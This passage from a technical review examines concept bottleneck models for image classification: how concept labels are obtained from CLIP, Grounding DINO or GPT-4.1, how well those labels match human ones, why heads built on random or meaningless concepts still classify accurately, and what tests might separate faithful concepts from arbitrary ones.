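Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, take the labels from a different dataset. They start with a trained backbone and leave its weights unchanged. To add the concept "stripes", they run 50 pairs of images, with and without stripes, through the backbone and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction $v$ at right angles to the classifier's boundary then represents stripes. For a new image with backbone features $h(x)$, the concept value is

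$$\hat{c} = \frac{h(x) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

which measures how far the features extend in that direction. For a skin lesion classifier, they learned eight concepts, such as "blue-whitish veil", from a separate collection of lesion images. The method assumes that a concept looks similar enough in both datasets for one direction to work in both.

Some backbones do not need example images. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, turns images and text into lists of numbers in the same space, so the numbers for the word "stripes" can serve as the concept's direction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that CLIP represents everyday concepts such as "red" or "thorns" more reliably than specialist ones such as "blue-whitish veils".

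Label-free concept bottleneck models, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, automate the list of concepts as well. A language model (originally GPT-3) proposes properties that should help to identify each class. CLIP scores every training image against every property, and the developer trains a concept layer on another backbone to reproduce the scores. Each score is a cosine similarity between the numbers $u$ for the image and $t$ for the text:

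$$\text{sim}(u,t) = \frac{u \cdot t}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

The label-free method first standardises and cubes the numbers so that strong matches count for more. A high score means that the image and the phrase go together in CLIP's space, but the property may not be visible in the image. A photograph of a harbour could score high for "boat" with no boat in it. The proposed properties can also be impossible to see, as with the lists De Santis and colleagues found for skin lesions, which included "warm to the touch" and "medical report".

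VLG-CBM replaces the similarity score with an object detector, Grounding DINO, which takes a phrase and draws boxes around matching parts of the image. A concept's label is 1 if any of its boxes has a confidence above a fixed threshold, and 0 otherwise. This ties the label to a place in the image. But the original procedure assigns concepts to classes and searches for each concept only in images of its assigned classes. De Santis and colleagues point out that learning such a concept is nearly the same as learning the class. If "red throat" is assigned to only one species, a unit can match the labels by recognising that species.

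De Santis and colleagues instead name features that the network has already learned. GPT-4.1 proposes a name for each feature after seeing ten images that strongly activate the feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. De Santis and colleagues call this name "only a hypothesis", so they have GPT-4.1 label about 1,000 images for the named concept and train a new concept unit on those labels, rather than using the feature itself. Labelling costs about $0.14 per concept. GPT-4.1 wrongly gave some features of moles names that described skin tone, probably because it read too much into the highlighting of the skin around the mole.

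To check the new units, De Santis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the test images too. They report the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a unit gives a higher value to a random image with the concept than to a random image without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Their units averaged 0.90 on birds, compared with 0.62 for a version of VLG-CBM that searches for every concept in every image. But they graded each method against its own machine-made labels, so a unit that reproduces GPT-4.1's mistakes would score well. They say only that their concepts are consistent and learnable.

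### How far machine labels agree with human ones

Datasets with human labels allow a stricter check. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, used three of them: computer-generated pictures of simple objects (Shapes3D), photographs of celebrities, and the bird photographs. They gave every labelling model the list of concepts that the human annotators had used, so bad concept lists could not affect the results.

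| Source of labels | Simple objects (precision / recall) | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3, asked yes/no questions | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The pictures that would be easiest for a person to label got the worst labels. Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic images look unlike the models' training images, since colours and shapes themselves must have been common in the training data. They chose small models to keep costs down. Current multimodal models are much stronger than LLaVA-Phi3 and would probably label more accurately, but label quality differed enough between datasets that good labels on one are weak evidence about another.

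Poor concept labels produce inaccurate concept units, even when the model's final answers are good. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) reports that, on the simple objects, a label-free model reached an F1 score of 0.96 on the answer but only 0.57 on the concepts. A bottleneck trained on all the human labels reached 0.99 on both. With only 0.71 percent of the human labels, an ordinary bottleneck still reached 0.94 on the answer and 0.77 on the concepts. On these images, that small set of human labels produced more accurate concept units than machine labels for the whole training set.

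Debole and colleagues also measured whether each unit is specific to its own concept. They trained a second model to predict the true concepts from the units' values and recorded how much it relied on unit $i$ when predicting concept $j$. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of unit $i$'s total importance that goes to concept $j$, and there are $k$ concepts, the unit's disentanglement score is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij} \log_k P_{ij}$$

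A unit scores 1 if it is informative about only one concept and 0 if it is equally informative about all of them. On birds, the average was 0.75 with human labels, 0.60 for VLG-CBM and 0.19 for the label-free model. A unit would get these scores if it were equally informative about 3, 7 and 46 of the 112 concepts, respectively. Even the human-labelled units average below 1, which is unsurprising because many attributes occur together on the same species.

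### Training a concept layer or probing for one

Training a network with a concept layer takes more work than looking for the concepts in an existing network. To test whether the extra work is worthwhile, Koh and colleagues trained ordinary networks to predict severity or species without concept labels. They then fitted a linear probe for each concept, which is a linear model trained to predict the concept from the network's internal features.

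| | Trained concept layer | Best linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Knees, concept error (RMSE) | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Knees, correlation with the labels | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Birds, share of concept values wrong | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Birds, F1 score | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The knee concepts are standardised, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. Probes on a self-explaining neural network, a design meant to learn interpretable features without concept labels, did no better on knees than probes on the ordinary network. A linear model can extract a good deal of information about spurs and wing colours from an ordinary network, but less than from one trained to detect them.

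This matters for post-hoc bottlenecks, whose concept layers are essentially linear probes on a frozen backbone. The gap could be smaller for a backbone such as CLIP, which learned from a far wider range of images and texts than one trained only to classify birds. The comparison is also limited because birds of the same species share the same labels, so a low error could come from seeing the wings or from recognising the species.

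### Which part of the image a unit depends on

One way to tell these apart is to find out which pixels affect a unit's value. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) did this for bottlenecks trained on the knee and bird datasets, using saliency methods, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to an output. Their main method, integrated gradients, gradually changes a baseline image into the real one and adds up each pixel's effect on the output along the way.

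In the bird examples that Margeloiu and colleagues show, the units for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and the units for "leg color" did not depend on the leg. This held for both joint and independent training, and on training images where the models had predicted the concepts correctly. These examples cannot settle whether the units mean what their names say, because they are saliency maps of only a few birds, and Margeloiu and colleagues write that existing saliency methods may be unsuited to concept bottlenecks.

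In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Huang, Song and colleagues measured the problem across the whole bird dataset, which records the positions of 15 body parts in each photograph. For each concept about a body part, they computed a saliency map for every image with that concept, placed a 90-by-90-pixel box around the map's strongest point and checked whether the annotated part was inside. Ordinary concept bottlenecks passed this test 11.7 to 26.2 percent of the time, depending on the backbone. Label-free models passed 12.0 to 32.3 percent of the time, and post-hoc models 10.7 to 46.4 percent.

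Removing parts of an image gives evidence about what a concept unit responds to that does not depend on a saliency map. For one photograph of a bird, a unit for "grey forehead" gave a probability of 86.4 percent, and it still gave 82.7 percent after the bird's head was removed.

Huang and colleagues blame average pooling. The network averages its features over all image positions before it computes the concepts, which mixes features from the head and the belly. Their alternative compares each position separately with learned prototypes of bird parts and computes the concepts from the best matches. Together with extra training terms that keep features aligned with image positions, this raised the score to between 42.4 and 70.5 percent, while species accuracy stayed about the same. Some of the improvement could come from the measurement, because the new model supplies its own location maps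 while the older ones need a saliency method. But blanking out the relevant body part lowered concept accuracy much more with the extra training terms than without them, so those terms did change what the units depend on.

The training data can matter as much as the architecture. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) trained bottlenecks on synthetic images of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, such as "four of clubs", and the task was to name the poker hand. In one version of the data, any three of the 52 cards could appear together. In another, each type of hand always used the same three cards, so the two and the four of hearts appeared only together.

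Concept accuracy was above 99.9 percent in both versions, and slightly higher with fixed hands. With random cards, most units had 70 to 80 percent of their positive saliency on the correct card. For an ordinary network trained without concept labels, the figure was 30 to 40 percent, about what an even spread over three cards would give. With fixed hands, most units had little saliency on the correct card. The two of hearts and the four of hearts always appear together in that data, so a unit for one can use the pixels of the other without making an error. The four of clubs appeared in two different hands, and its unit did depend mainly on the correct card.

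The results were less clear on chest x-rays, where software had extracted the concept labels from radiologists' reports. Furby and colleagues compared the saliency maps with outlines that two radiologists had drawn around each finding. Even for the best concept, just under 40 percent of the saliency fell inside the outline. When the researchers kept only images in which the same findings always occurred together, the maps highlighted nearly the same area for every finding.

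Correlated concepts may not be the only cause. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports that concept units can depend on pixels outside the relevant region even in datasets with no shortcuts to learn.

A unit that depends on the wrong part of the image can still be faithful under the definition of Schmalwasser and colleagues. If leg colour always follows from the rest of the bird, a unit that ignores the legs can predict their colour perfectly, as a birdwatcher who cannot see the legs might. But the unit will fail when the relationship changes, for instance with a new species that combines a familiar body with a different leg colour. And if the unit recognises the species first and outputs the leg colour that goes with it, the explanation is circular, because the model lists "yellow legs" as a reason for the same answer it used to infer them.

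### Applying the correct rule to the same concept values

On real photographs, it is hard to tell a bad concept layer from a bad head, because nobody knows exactly how the concepts should combine. Schmalwasser and colleagues avoided this problem with a synthetic dataset called Elements, where the correct rule for going from concepts to classes is known. Each image in their task shows a single object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. The model has to assign the object to one of 36 classes, so guessing would be right 2.8 percent of the time.

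One experiment trained concept layers on top of a small, frozen image network, using labels from different sources. It then compared two heads for each layer. One was trained on the layer's outputs in the usual way, and the other applied the correct rule to the same outputs.

| Labels used to train the concept layer | Concept accuracy on the task's images | Learned head | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
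| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, images of several objects that all have the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, images where at least one object has the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, out-of-domain images such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25 percent random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP scores | 56% | 99% | 54% |
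| DINOv3 scores | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned heads were almost perfect in every row because a trained head does not need the units' values to match their names. Heads can even do well on random directions in the backbone's features. If the "striped" unit responds to spots, training can give it a large weight for the spotted classes, and the answers will be right. A reader who relied on the unit's name would then misunderstand the rule, even though every weight is visible.

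Concept accuracy was not a reliable warning either. The layer trained on Grounding DINO's labels got 85 percent of the concept values right, yet applying the correct rule to those values did hardly better than guessing. One likely reason is that most concepts are absent from any given image. If there are ten concepts and each object has three of them, a layer that outputs "no" for every concept is 70 percent accurate, but the correct rule can never identify an object from its outputs. Grounding DINO did have trouble finding concepts that were present.

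The layer trained on images of several objects showed the opposite pattern, with 70 percent concept accuracy but 99 percent for the correct rule. Its concept directions were almost the same as the reference directions that Schmalwasser and colleagues computed from the task's own images (cosine similarity 0.97). So the units probably ranked the images correctly but had the cut-off between "yes" and "no" in the wrong place.

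Grounding DINO learned from natural images, so labeling geometric shapes on a white background is an extreme test for it. On bird photographs, its labels agreed closely with human ones in the tests by Debole and colleagues. The 4 percent is not a typical result, but it shows how completely a learned head can hide a failure. Developers can run a similar test on real data if they have some human concept labels for the task. They can train one head on the human labels, as in the independent scheme of Koh and colleagues, and another on the detector's values, then measure how much worse the first head does when both are given the detector's values.

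Without any such labels, developers can at least check whether the images used to learn the concepts resemble those of the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a result from the theory of domain adaptation. Leaving out terms that they treat as constant or negligible, it states that

$$\text{concept error on the task} \;\le\; \text{concept error on the source images} + \tfrac{1}{2} d, \qquad d \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$$

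Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate of a simple classifier trained to tell the two sets of images apart from their backbone features. If the classifier can only guess, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 0. If it makes no mistakes, $d$ is 2 and the formula sets no limit on the concept error, so $d$ is better for comparing possible sources of concept images than for predicting an error rate.

In comparisons among the four sets of Elements images, $d$ correlated above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy from one set to another. The correlation was above 0.85 for bird photographs and Broden, a general collection of images with labelled objects and textures, though this check used only two datasets. The formula also assumes that people would apply the concept's name in the same way to both sets, so $d$ does not measure any difference between what "striped" means on a bird and on a fabric.

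### Why random label errors do less harm than systematic ones

The layer trained on labels with 25 percent random errors did far better under the correct rule than the one trained on Grounding DINO's labels, although the two layers matched their training labels about equally often (75 and 74 percent). Performance under the correct rule depends on whether the label errors follow a pattern that the concept layer can learn.

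Write $c$ for the true value of a concept, $\tilde{c}$ for the label used in training, $\hat{c}$ for the unit's output and $h_j$ for a backbone feature. With the usual losses, training a linear concept layer ends when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{c} - \tilde{c})\, h_j\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every feature } j$$

If this average were not zero for some feature, changing that feature's weight would lower the loss. The same weights would be the best ones for the true labels if the average were also zero with $c$ in place of $\tilde{c}$. That average splits into two parts:

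$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{c} - c)\, h_j\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{c} - \tilde{c})\, h_j\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c} - c)\, h_j\big]$$

The first part is zero because training has finished. The second contains only the label errors $\tilde{c} - c$ and the features. So the layer ends up with the right weights if the errors are unrelated to every feature, even when there are many errors.

Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labelling model that reports a boat whenever it detects water. The backbone has features for water, and the concept layer can lower its loss by using them, so the "boat" unit becomes partly a water detector. More images labelled in the same way would only reinforce the mistake.

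Random errors give the layer no such pattern to learn. Suppose someone flips 25 percent of the labels for "striped" at random. The average label is then 0.75 for striped objects and 0.25 for all others. No feature can predict which labels were flipped, so with enough images the unit's best outputs are about equal to these averages. Strictly, the flips do not satisfy the condition above, because they lower only true ones and raise only true zeros. This moves the outputs towards 0.5, but they stay on the correct side of it. This fits the experiment, where the layer matched 75 percent of the noisy labels it was trained on and 98 percent of the true ones.

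Machine labelling errors are usually systematic. Schmalwasser and colleagues found statistically significant correlations between backbone features and the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO, on both the shapes and the first 50 bird attributes. They suggest choosing between labelling models by the average strength of these correlations. On the shapes, this would favour Grounding DINO, which had the lowest average (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3). But the layer trained on Grounding DINO's labels scored 4 percent under the correct rule, compared with 54 percent for the layer trained on CLIP's scores and 78 percent for the one trained on DINOv3's. The differences in correlation are small, and the average does not reflect how large the errors are or which concepts they affect.

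## Why meaningless concepts can score as well as real ones

In the Elements experiments, trained heads classified almost perfectly on concept layers with badly wrong labels. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) used concepts unrelated to the images. They trained models to sort photographs into 100 ImageNet classes using the features of a frozen ResNet-50. One bottleneck used 2,500 random strings of 5 to 14 letters, such as "qkfns", as its concepts. Another used words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "emperors". As in label-free bottlenecks, a linear detector learned to reproduce a vision-language model's scores for each string or word, and a linear head predicted the class from the reproduced scores. Both bottlenecks classified more than 85 percent of the images correctly, compared with 91.3 percent for a linear classifier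 that reads the ResNet's features directly.

### Two linear layers make one

Write $h$ for the backbone's features, $W_c$ for the matrix with one row of weights per concept, and $W_f$ for the weights of the head. The detector computes $W_c h$ and the head multiplies the result by $W_f$:

$$W_f (W_c h) = (W_f W_c)\, h = W h$$

The two layers together are a single linear classifier on the features, with weights $W$. Training the head means searching for the $W_f$ that makes $W$ most accurate, and that search doesn't use the concepts' names.

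Suppose there are only two features, and the best classifier has the weights (1, -1), so that its score is $h_1 - h_2$. A designer inserts two concepts with arbitrary weights, "magistrate" with (2, 1) and "emperors" with (1, 1). A head that gives them the weights 2 and -3 restores the best classifier exactly:

$$2\,(2, 1) - 3\,(1, 1) = (1, -1)$$

For an image with features (5, 3), the best classifier's score is 2. The concept values are 13 for "magistrate" and 8 for "emperors", and the head computes 26 - 24 = 2. The two scores also match for every other image. A display of this prediction would list "magistrate" with a contribution of 26 and "emperors" with -24, and a reader could check the sum without learning anything true about the image.

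The designer could have picked any two concepts whose rows point in different directions, because multiplying $W$ by the inverse of $W_c$ gives a suitable head. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem and find it in post-hoc bottlenecks, label-free bottlenecks and VLG-CBM.

The 2020 bird model also has a linear concept layer followed by a linear head, but its backbone was trained on the concept labels too, so its features depended on the concepts. The problem is worse with a frozen backbone, whose features may contain everything the classifier needs before anyone chooses a concept.

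### When the concept layer is narrower than the features

If "magistrate" were the only concept, the head could produce only multiples of (2, 1), and (1, -1) is not one of them. Adding a second concept with the row (4, 2) would not help, because it points in the same direction. The head can restore a classifier exactly only if its weights for each class are a weighted sum of the concept rows, which means they lie in the span of those rows.

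Rows of random numbers meet this condition once there are as many concepts as features. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so a list of 2,500 strings is long enough. (The strings' scores may still have given fewer than 2,048 independent directions, which could explain part of the gap to 91.3 percent.)

With fewer concepts, the head can only approximate the classifier. *VLG-CBM* includes a proof that for $k$ random concepts and $d$ features, the expected squared error in a class score satisfies

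$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max} \Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big) \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge d$$

Here $w$ is the weight vector of the classifier that the head is meant to match, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the features in the direction where they vary most. The factor $1 - k/d$ appears because $k$ random directions capture, on average, a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$. With 64 concepts and 512 features, the factor reduces the bound by only an eighth.

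Accuracy recovers much faster than the bound suggests. A classifier only has to give the right class the highest score, not get every score exactly right, and real features vary far more in some directions than in others. In an experiment in *Concept Flow Models*, 64 random dictionary phrases on 512 CLIP features were enough for 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Having few classes makes this easier because only the differences between class scores matter, so a ten-class classifier needs at most nine directions.

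The same paper compares random phrases with concepts that a language model proposed for the task. The two lists were the same length, and neither head had a sparsity penalty.

| Task | Classes | Concepts | Random phrases | Proposed concepts | All 512 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| Human actions (UCF-101) | 101 | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
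| Birds | 200 | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |

The proposed concepts have a clear advantage only for birds and, to a lesser extent, actions. Bird species differ in small details, and phrases from a general dictionary probably point mostly in directions where birds hardly vary. Even for birds, the advantage depends on the number of concepts. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) reports that 512 random phrases classified birds as well as 512 attributes written by GPT-3, but did much worse when there were only 64.

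Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the words in the concept layer with random numbers. They compared these layers with layers of the same size built from Broden, from the knowledge graph ConceptNet and from concepts written by GPT-3.5. The real concepts were only marginally better on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, birds and the Elements shapes. They also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the backbone's features from the random concept values. The decoder's error fell steadily as the layer grew, which fits the explanation that the head uses features recovered from the concept values.

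A random layer of equal size is therefore a useful control. *Concept Flow Models* reports the relative gain in accuracy over that control. For the proposed concepts above, the gain ranges from 1.6 percent on Tiny ImageNet to 24.7 percent on birds. Tapli and colleagues think comparing relevant and irrelevant concept lists should become standard practice.

But a model can beat the control even if its units have the wrong names. Shuffling the names among the units of a trained model would make nearly every explanation false without changing any prediction, so no measure of task accuracy could detect the error. Debole and colleagues tested models with machine-made labels and found that prediction performance and concept quality were not strongly correlated.

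### Why random directions preserve so much

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about random projections, helps to explain why relatively few random concepts are enough. Take two images whose features differ by a vector $u$, and a concept unit whose weights $r$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The unit's values for the two images differ by $r \cdot u$. One such difference is a poor guide to how far apart the images are, but its square equals $\lVert u \rVert^2$ on average. With $K$ units,

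$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} (r_i \cdot u)^2 \approx \lVert u \rVert^2$$

with a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/K}$, or 10 percent for 200 units. The lemma extends this from one pair of images to all pairs at once. The number of units it requires grows with the logarithm of the number of images and does not depend on the number of features. Going from a thousand images to a million only doubles it.

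If crows lie close together and far from ravens in the backbone's feature space, they will also do so in the values of a few hundred random concepts. A head trained on those values can then separate crows from ravens much as it would have with the original features.

The basic lemma covers a fixed collection of images, but Schmalwasser and colleagues use a later version that covers every point on a smooth surface. There is evidence that a network's features for realistic images lie close to such a surface, with a number of dimensions $m$ far smaller than the number of features $d$, though Schmalwasser and colleagues say this may not always be so. When they do, the number of random concepts needed grows in proportion to $m$ but only with the logarithm of $d$, and rises if the surface is strongly curved. A layer much narrower than the features can then preserve almost all of their geometry,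 and a flexible enough head could rebuild the features and classify as if the bottleneck were not there.

They also construct such a head explicitly, using three stricter premises:

- The features lie in a flat subspace with $m$ dimensions, so $h = Uz$, where $z$ is a list of $m$ numbers and $U$ is a fixed matrix.
- The original classifier is linear up to the final softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities. It computes $\text{softmax}(W_g h)$.
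- The concept values are $\hat{c} = \sigma(Ph)$, where $P$ is a random matrix with $K \ge m$ rows and $\sigma$ is an invertible function such as tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from -1 to 1.

The head first undoes $\sigma$, which leaves $PUz$. The matrix $PU$ has at least as many rows as columns, and because $P$ is random, its columns are independent with probability 1. Multiplying by its pseudoinverse $(PU)^\dagger$ therefore recovers $z$, multiplying by $U$ gives the original features, and the original classifier does the rest:

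$$f(\hat{c}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_g\, U\, (PU)^\dagger\, \sigma^{-1}(\hat{c})\big)$$

For example, suppose three features always take the form $(z, 2z, -z)$. A single meaningless concept with weights (1, 1, 1) then has the value $2z$. Halving it gives $z$, which determines all three features.

The first premise is the hardest to satisfy. Real features lie only roughly in a low-dimensional set, which need not be flat, so a real head will recover them only approximately. The second premise matches the usual design, where the concept layer sits just before the network's last layer. Under the third, the concept layer can be narrower than the features because $K$ must be at least $m$, not $d$.

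Without $\sigma$, everything in front of the softmax is one matrix, so an ordinary linear head is enough. With $\sigma$, the head must also compute $\sigma^{-1}$, which requires nonlinear steps that a linear head lacks but a deep head can approximate. Applying an invertible function to the concept values therefore hinders a simple head somewhat but does little to stop a flexible one. The construction proves only that a suitable head exists, but the experiments with random layers suggest that training finds one that does nearly as well.

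### Adding a nonlinear step to the detector

Tapli and colleagues propose a different nonlinearity. They split the detector into two linear layers and put a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, between them. On the 100 ImageNet classes, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered this version's accuracy by about 25 points but made almost no difference to the linear version. The results with random strings also varied more between training runs.

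The nonlinear model reached about 85 percent accuracy with relevant concepts and still reached roughly 60 percent with random strings, on a task where guessing would be right 1 percent of the time. The lists also differed in length, with 4,751 relevant concepts against 2,500 strings, so the difference in meaning may not account for the whole drop. With relevant concepts, the ReLU lowered accuracy from 88.0 to 82.3 percent, though an additional training step then recovered part of the loss.

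According to Tapli and colleagues, the ReLU forces predictions to pass through the concept space. But everything after the ReLU is still linear:

$$W_f W_2\, \text{ReLU}(W_1 h)$$

The head $W_f$ and the detector's second layer $W_2$ merge into one matrix, as before. The concept list affects the result because it determines what the first layer $W_1$ learns. Hidden units that help reproduce the scores for "qkfns" may not help tell the classes apart, and the head cannot recover information that those units have dropped.

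Nothing in the design ensures that they drop it. A single ReLU destroys information, but two can preserve it, since

$$\text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(-a) = a$$

for any number $a$. A hidden layer with two units per feature can therefore pass every feature through intact, and if the second layer has enough independent rows, a linear head can again restore any classifier. How much protection the ReLU gives depends on the width of the hidden layer and the course of training, so developers would have to repeat the test with random strings for each new model.

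### Testing the list of concepts in advance

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to reject an irrelevant list before training anything. For each image, a vision-language model scores every concept on the list. They standardise the scores, keep the 100 highest, and convert them into positive shares $p_j$ that add up to one. The entropy of the shares,

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{100} p_j \log p_j$$

is 0 if one concept has the whole share and 4.61 if all 100 have equal shares. Relevant lists should have a lower average entropy, because only a few concepts on them should fit any particular image well.

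With the model SAIL, the test works well on the ImageNet photographs. The average entropy is 3.66 for the relevant list, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. Equal shares among 39, 90 and 96 concepts, respectively, would give the same entropies. With other models, the differences between the lists mostly disappear or change sign.

| Scoring model and images | Relevant concepts | Roman law | Random strings |
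|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL, ImageNet photographs | 3.66 | 4.50 | 4.57 |
| SAIL, birds | 4.31 | 4.49 | 4.55 |
| CLIP, ImageNet photographs | 4.48 | 4.48 | 4.56 |
| CLIP, birds | 4.46 | 4.42 | 4.54 |
| FLAIR, ImageNet photographs | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.57 |

A developer who relied on CLIP, the most common scoring model for these bottlenecks, would conclude that concepts from Roman law fit bird photographs better than the attributes people wrote for birds. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that no single threshold works for all scoring models.

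They also used the entropy to clean up a list that was three quarters bird attributes and one quarter random strings. At each step, they removed the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. Only 17.9 percent of the removed concepts were random strings. This was more than the 13.7 percent they report for removing concepts at random, but strings made up 25 percent of the list, so the procedure removed real attributes disproportionately often.

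Even a reliable entropy test would assess only the words on the list. A list of sensible bird attributes could pass easily, but a linear detector and head trained on it could still combine into the same classifier that random strings would produce.

### Using fewer concepts per decision

The proof in *VLG-CBM* suggests another remedy, which is to limit how many concepts the head can use. If random concepts score well because there are many of them, this limit should hurt them more than real ones. With five nonzero weights per class, the classifier's weights for each class must be a combination of just five rows, though training can still select which five. *VLG-CBM* compares random layers with two kinds of bottleneck under this limit.

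| Backbone and task | Random layer | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CLIP, birds | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| ResNet-18, birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

The limit separates random from real concepts far better than accuracy with a dense head does, except in the last row, where a random layer comes within seven points of VLG-CBM and beats the label-free model by 15. The backbone is probably responsible. If a network has already learned to separate the 200 species, its features for each species form a tight group, and a few arbitrary combinations of those features can tell the groups apart.

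VLG-CBM's high scores on birds are weak evidence that its concepts are meaningful. De Santis and colleagues replaced all its concept names with phrases such as "bird pizza", keeping the word "bird" so that Grounding DINO would still find some matches. The model then needed only one or two concepts per decision to match the accuracy of an ordinary network. Because VLG-CBM assigns concepts to classes before labelling, a "bird pizza" unit assigned to one species learns to detect that species. Limiting the number of concepts cannot prevent this, because one such unit is enough to give the right answer.

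When De Santis and colleagues had Grounding DINO search for every concept in every image, accuracy fell substantially with both real and random concept names, and real names did slightly better when the model used few concepts. With their own method, real names had an advantage at three to five concepts per decision but hardly any at ten or more. They conclude that limiting the number of concepts per decision reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because models built on random words still do much better than chance.

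*Concept Flow Models* instead makes the layers narrower by arranging the model as a tree. It groups the classes using CLIP's features, for instance into animals and vehicles, and gives each branching point its own short list of concepts. The probability of "cat" is the product of the probabilities of the branches that lead to it, with a small correction for each class. The concepts "vehicle body paint" and "side doors", which contributed to classifying a cat in a flat bottleneck, belong to the vehicle branch in the tree.

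With 60 random phrases divided among four branching points, the tree classified 76.5 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 89.2 percent for the flat layer. With 60 relevant concepts, the tree reached 91.6 percent. But when every branching point had as many random phrases as the whole flat layer, the tree's accuracy closely followed the flat layer's. Meaningless concepts therefore score worse in the tree because each branching point uses only a few concepts. This effect was modest on harder tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, the tree still reached 64.9 percent with random phrases, compared with 70.8 percent with relevant concepts.

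### The same classifier with true names

Tapli and colleagues call the concept layer in a linear bottleneck "mathematically redundant". This is true of the predictions, but the model's explanations can still be correct. For example, the first feature in the earlier classifier with weights (1, -1) might measure how black a bird's wings are, and the second how red its throat is. If a designer gives the concept "black wings" the row (1, 0) and "red throat" the row (0, 1), the head learns the weights 1 and -1. This model gives every image the same score as the one built from "magistrate" and "emperors", but its explanation, that black wings count for the species and a red throat counts against it, correctly describes how the classifier works.

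A linear classifier can be written as a sum of concepts in infinitely many ways, all equally accurate. High accuracy is therefore no evidence of whether the concepts match their names. That depends on whether the rows of $W_c$ are faithful.

The Elements experiments included linear layers of both kinds. The rows of the layer that Schmalwasser and colleagues trained on the task's own images had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the reference directions for the named concepts. For the layer trained on abstract patterns, the average was only 0.47. This was the layer with which the correct rule had failed, although the learned head was perfect.

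## What the bottleneck costs in accuracy when concepts are missing

A faithful concept layer can still lower accuracy, because the list may omit something the answer depends on. Suppose two species of gull have the same value for every attribute on the list and differ only in the colour of the ring around the eye, which isn't on it. A perfect detector sends the head the same numbers for both species, so the head must give the same answer for both. If the two are equally common, no head, however deep, can get more than half of these gulls right, while a network that takes the photograph as input could get all of them right.

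A concept set is incomplete if the input contains information about the answer that the concepts do not provide:

$$I(Y; X \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X, C) > 0$$

Here $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, for someone who knows only the concept values, and $H(Y \mid X, C)$ is the uncertainty for someone who also sees the image. For the gulls, the first is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the list is missing 1 bit of information that the image contains. If the species differed only in their calls, both would be 1 bit, because a photograph could not distinguish them. The list would count as complete for photographs, even though nobody could identify the species from a photograph with more than 50 percent accuracy.

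The best accuracy that any head can reach with the true concept values is

$$\sum_c P(c)\, \max_y P(y \mid c)$$

because the best response to each pattern of values $c$ is the most common answer for that pattern. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, used six yes/no concepts to sort photographs of celebrities into 256 classes. Six such concepts have at most 64 patterns, so a head that reads them as hard values can never name more than 64 of the classes.

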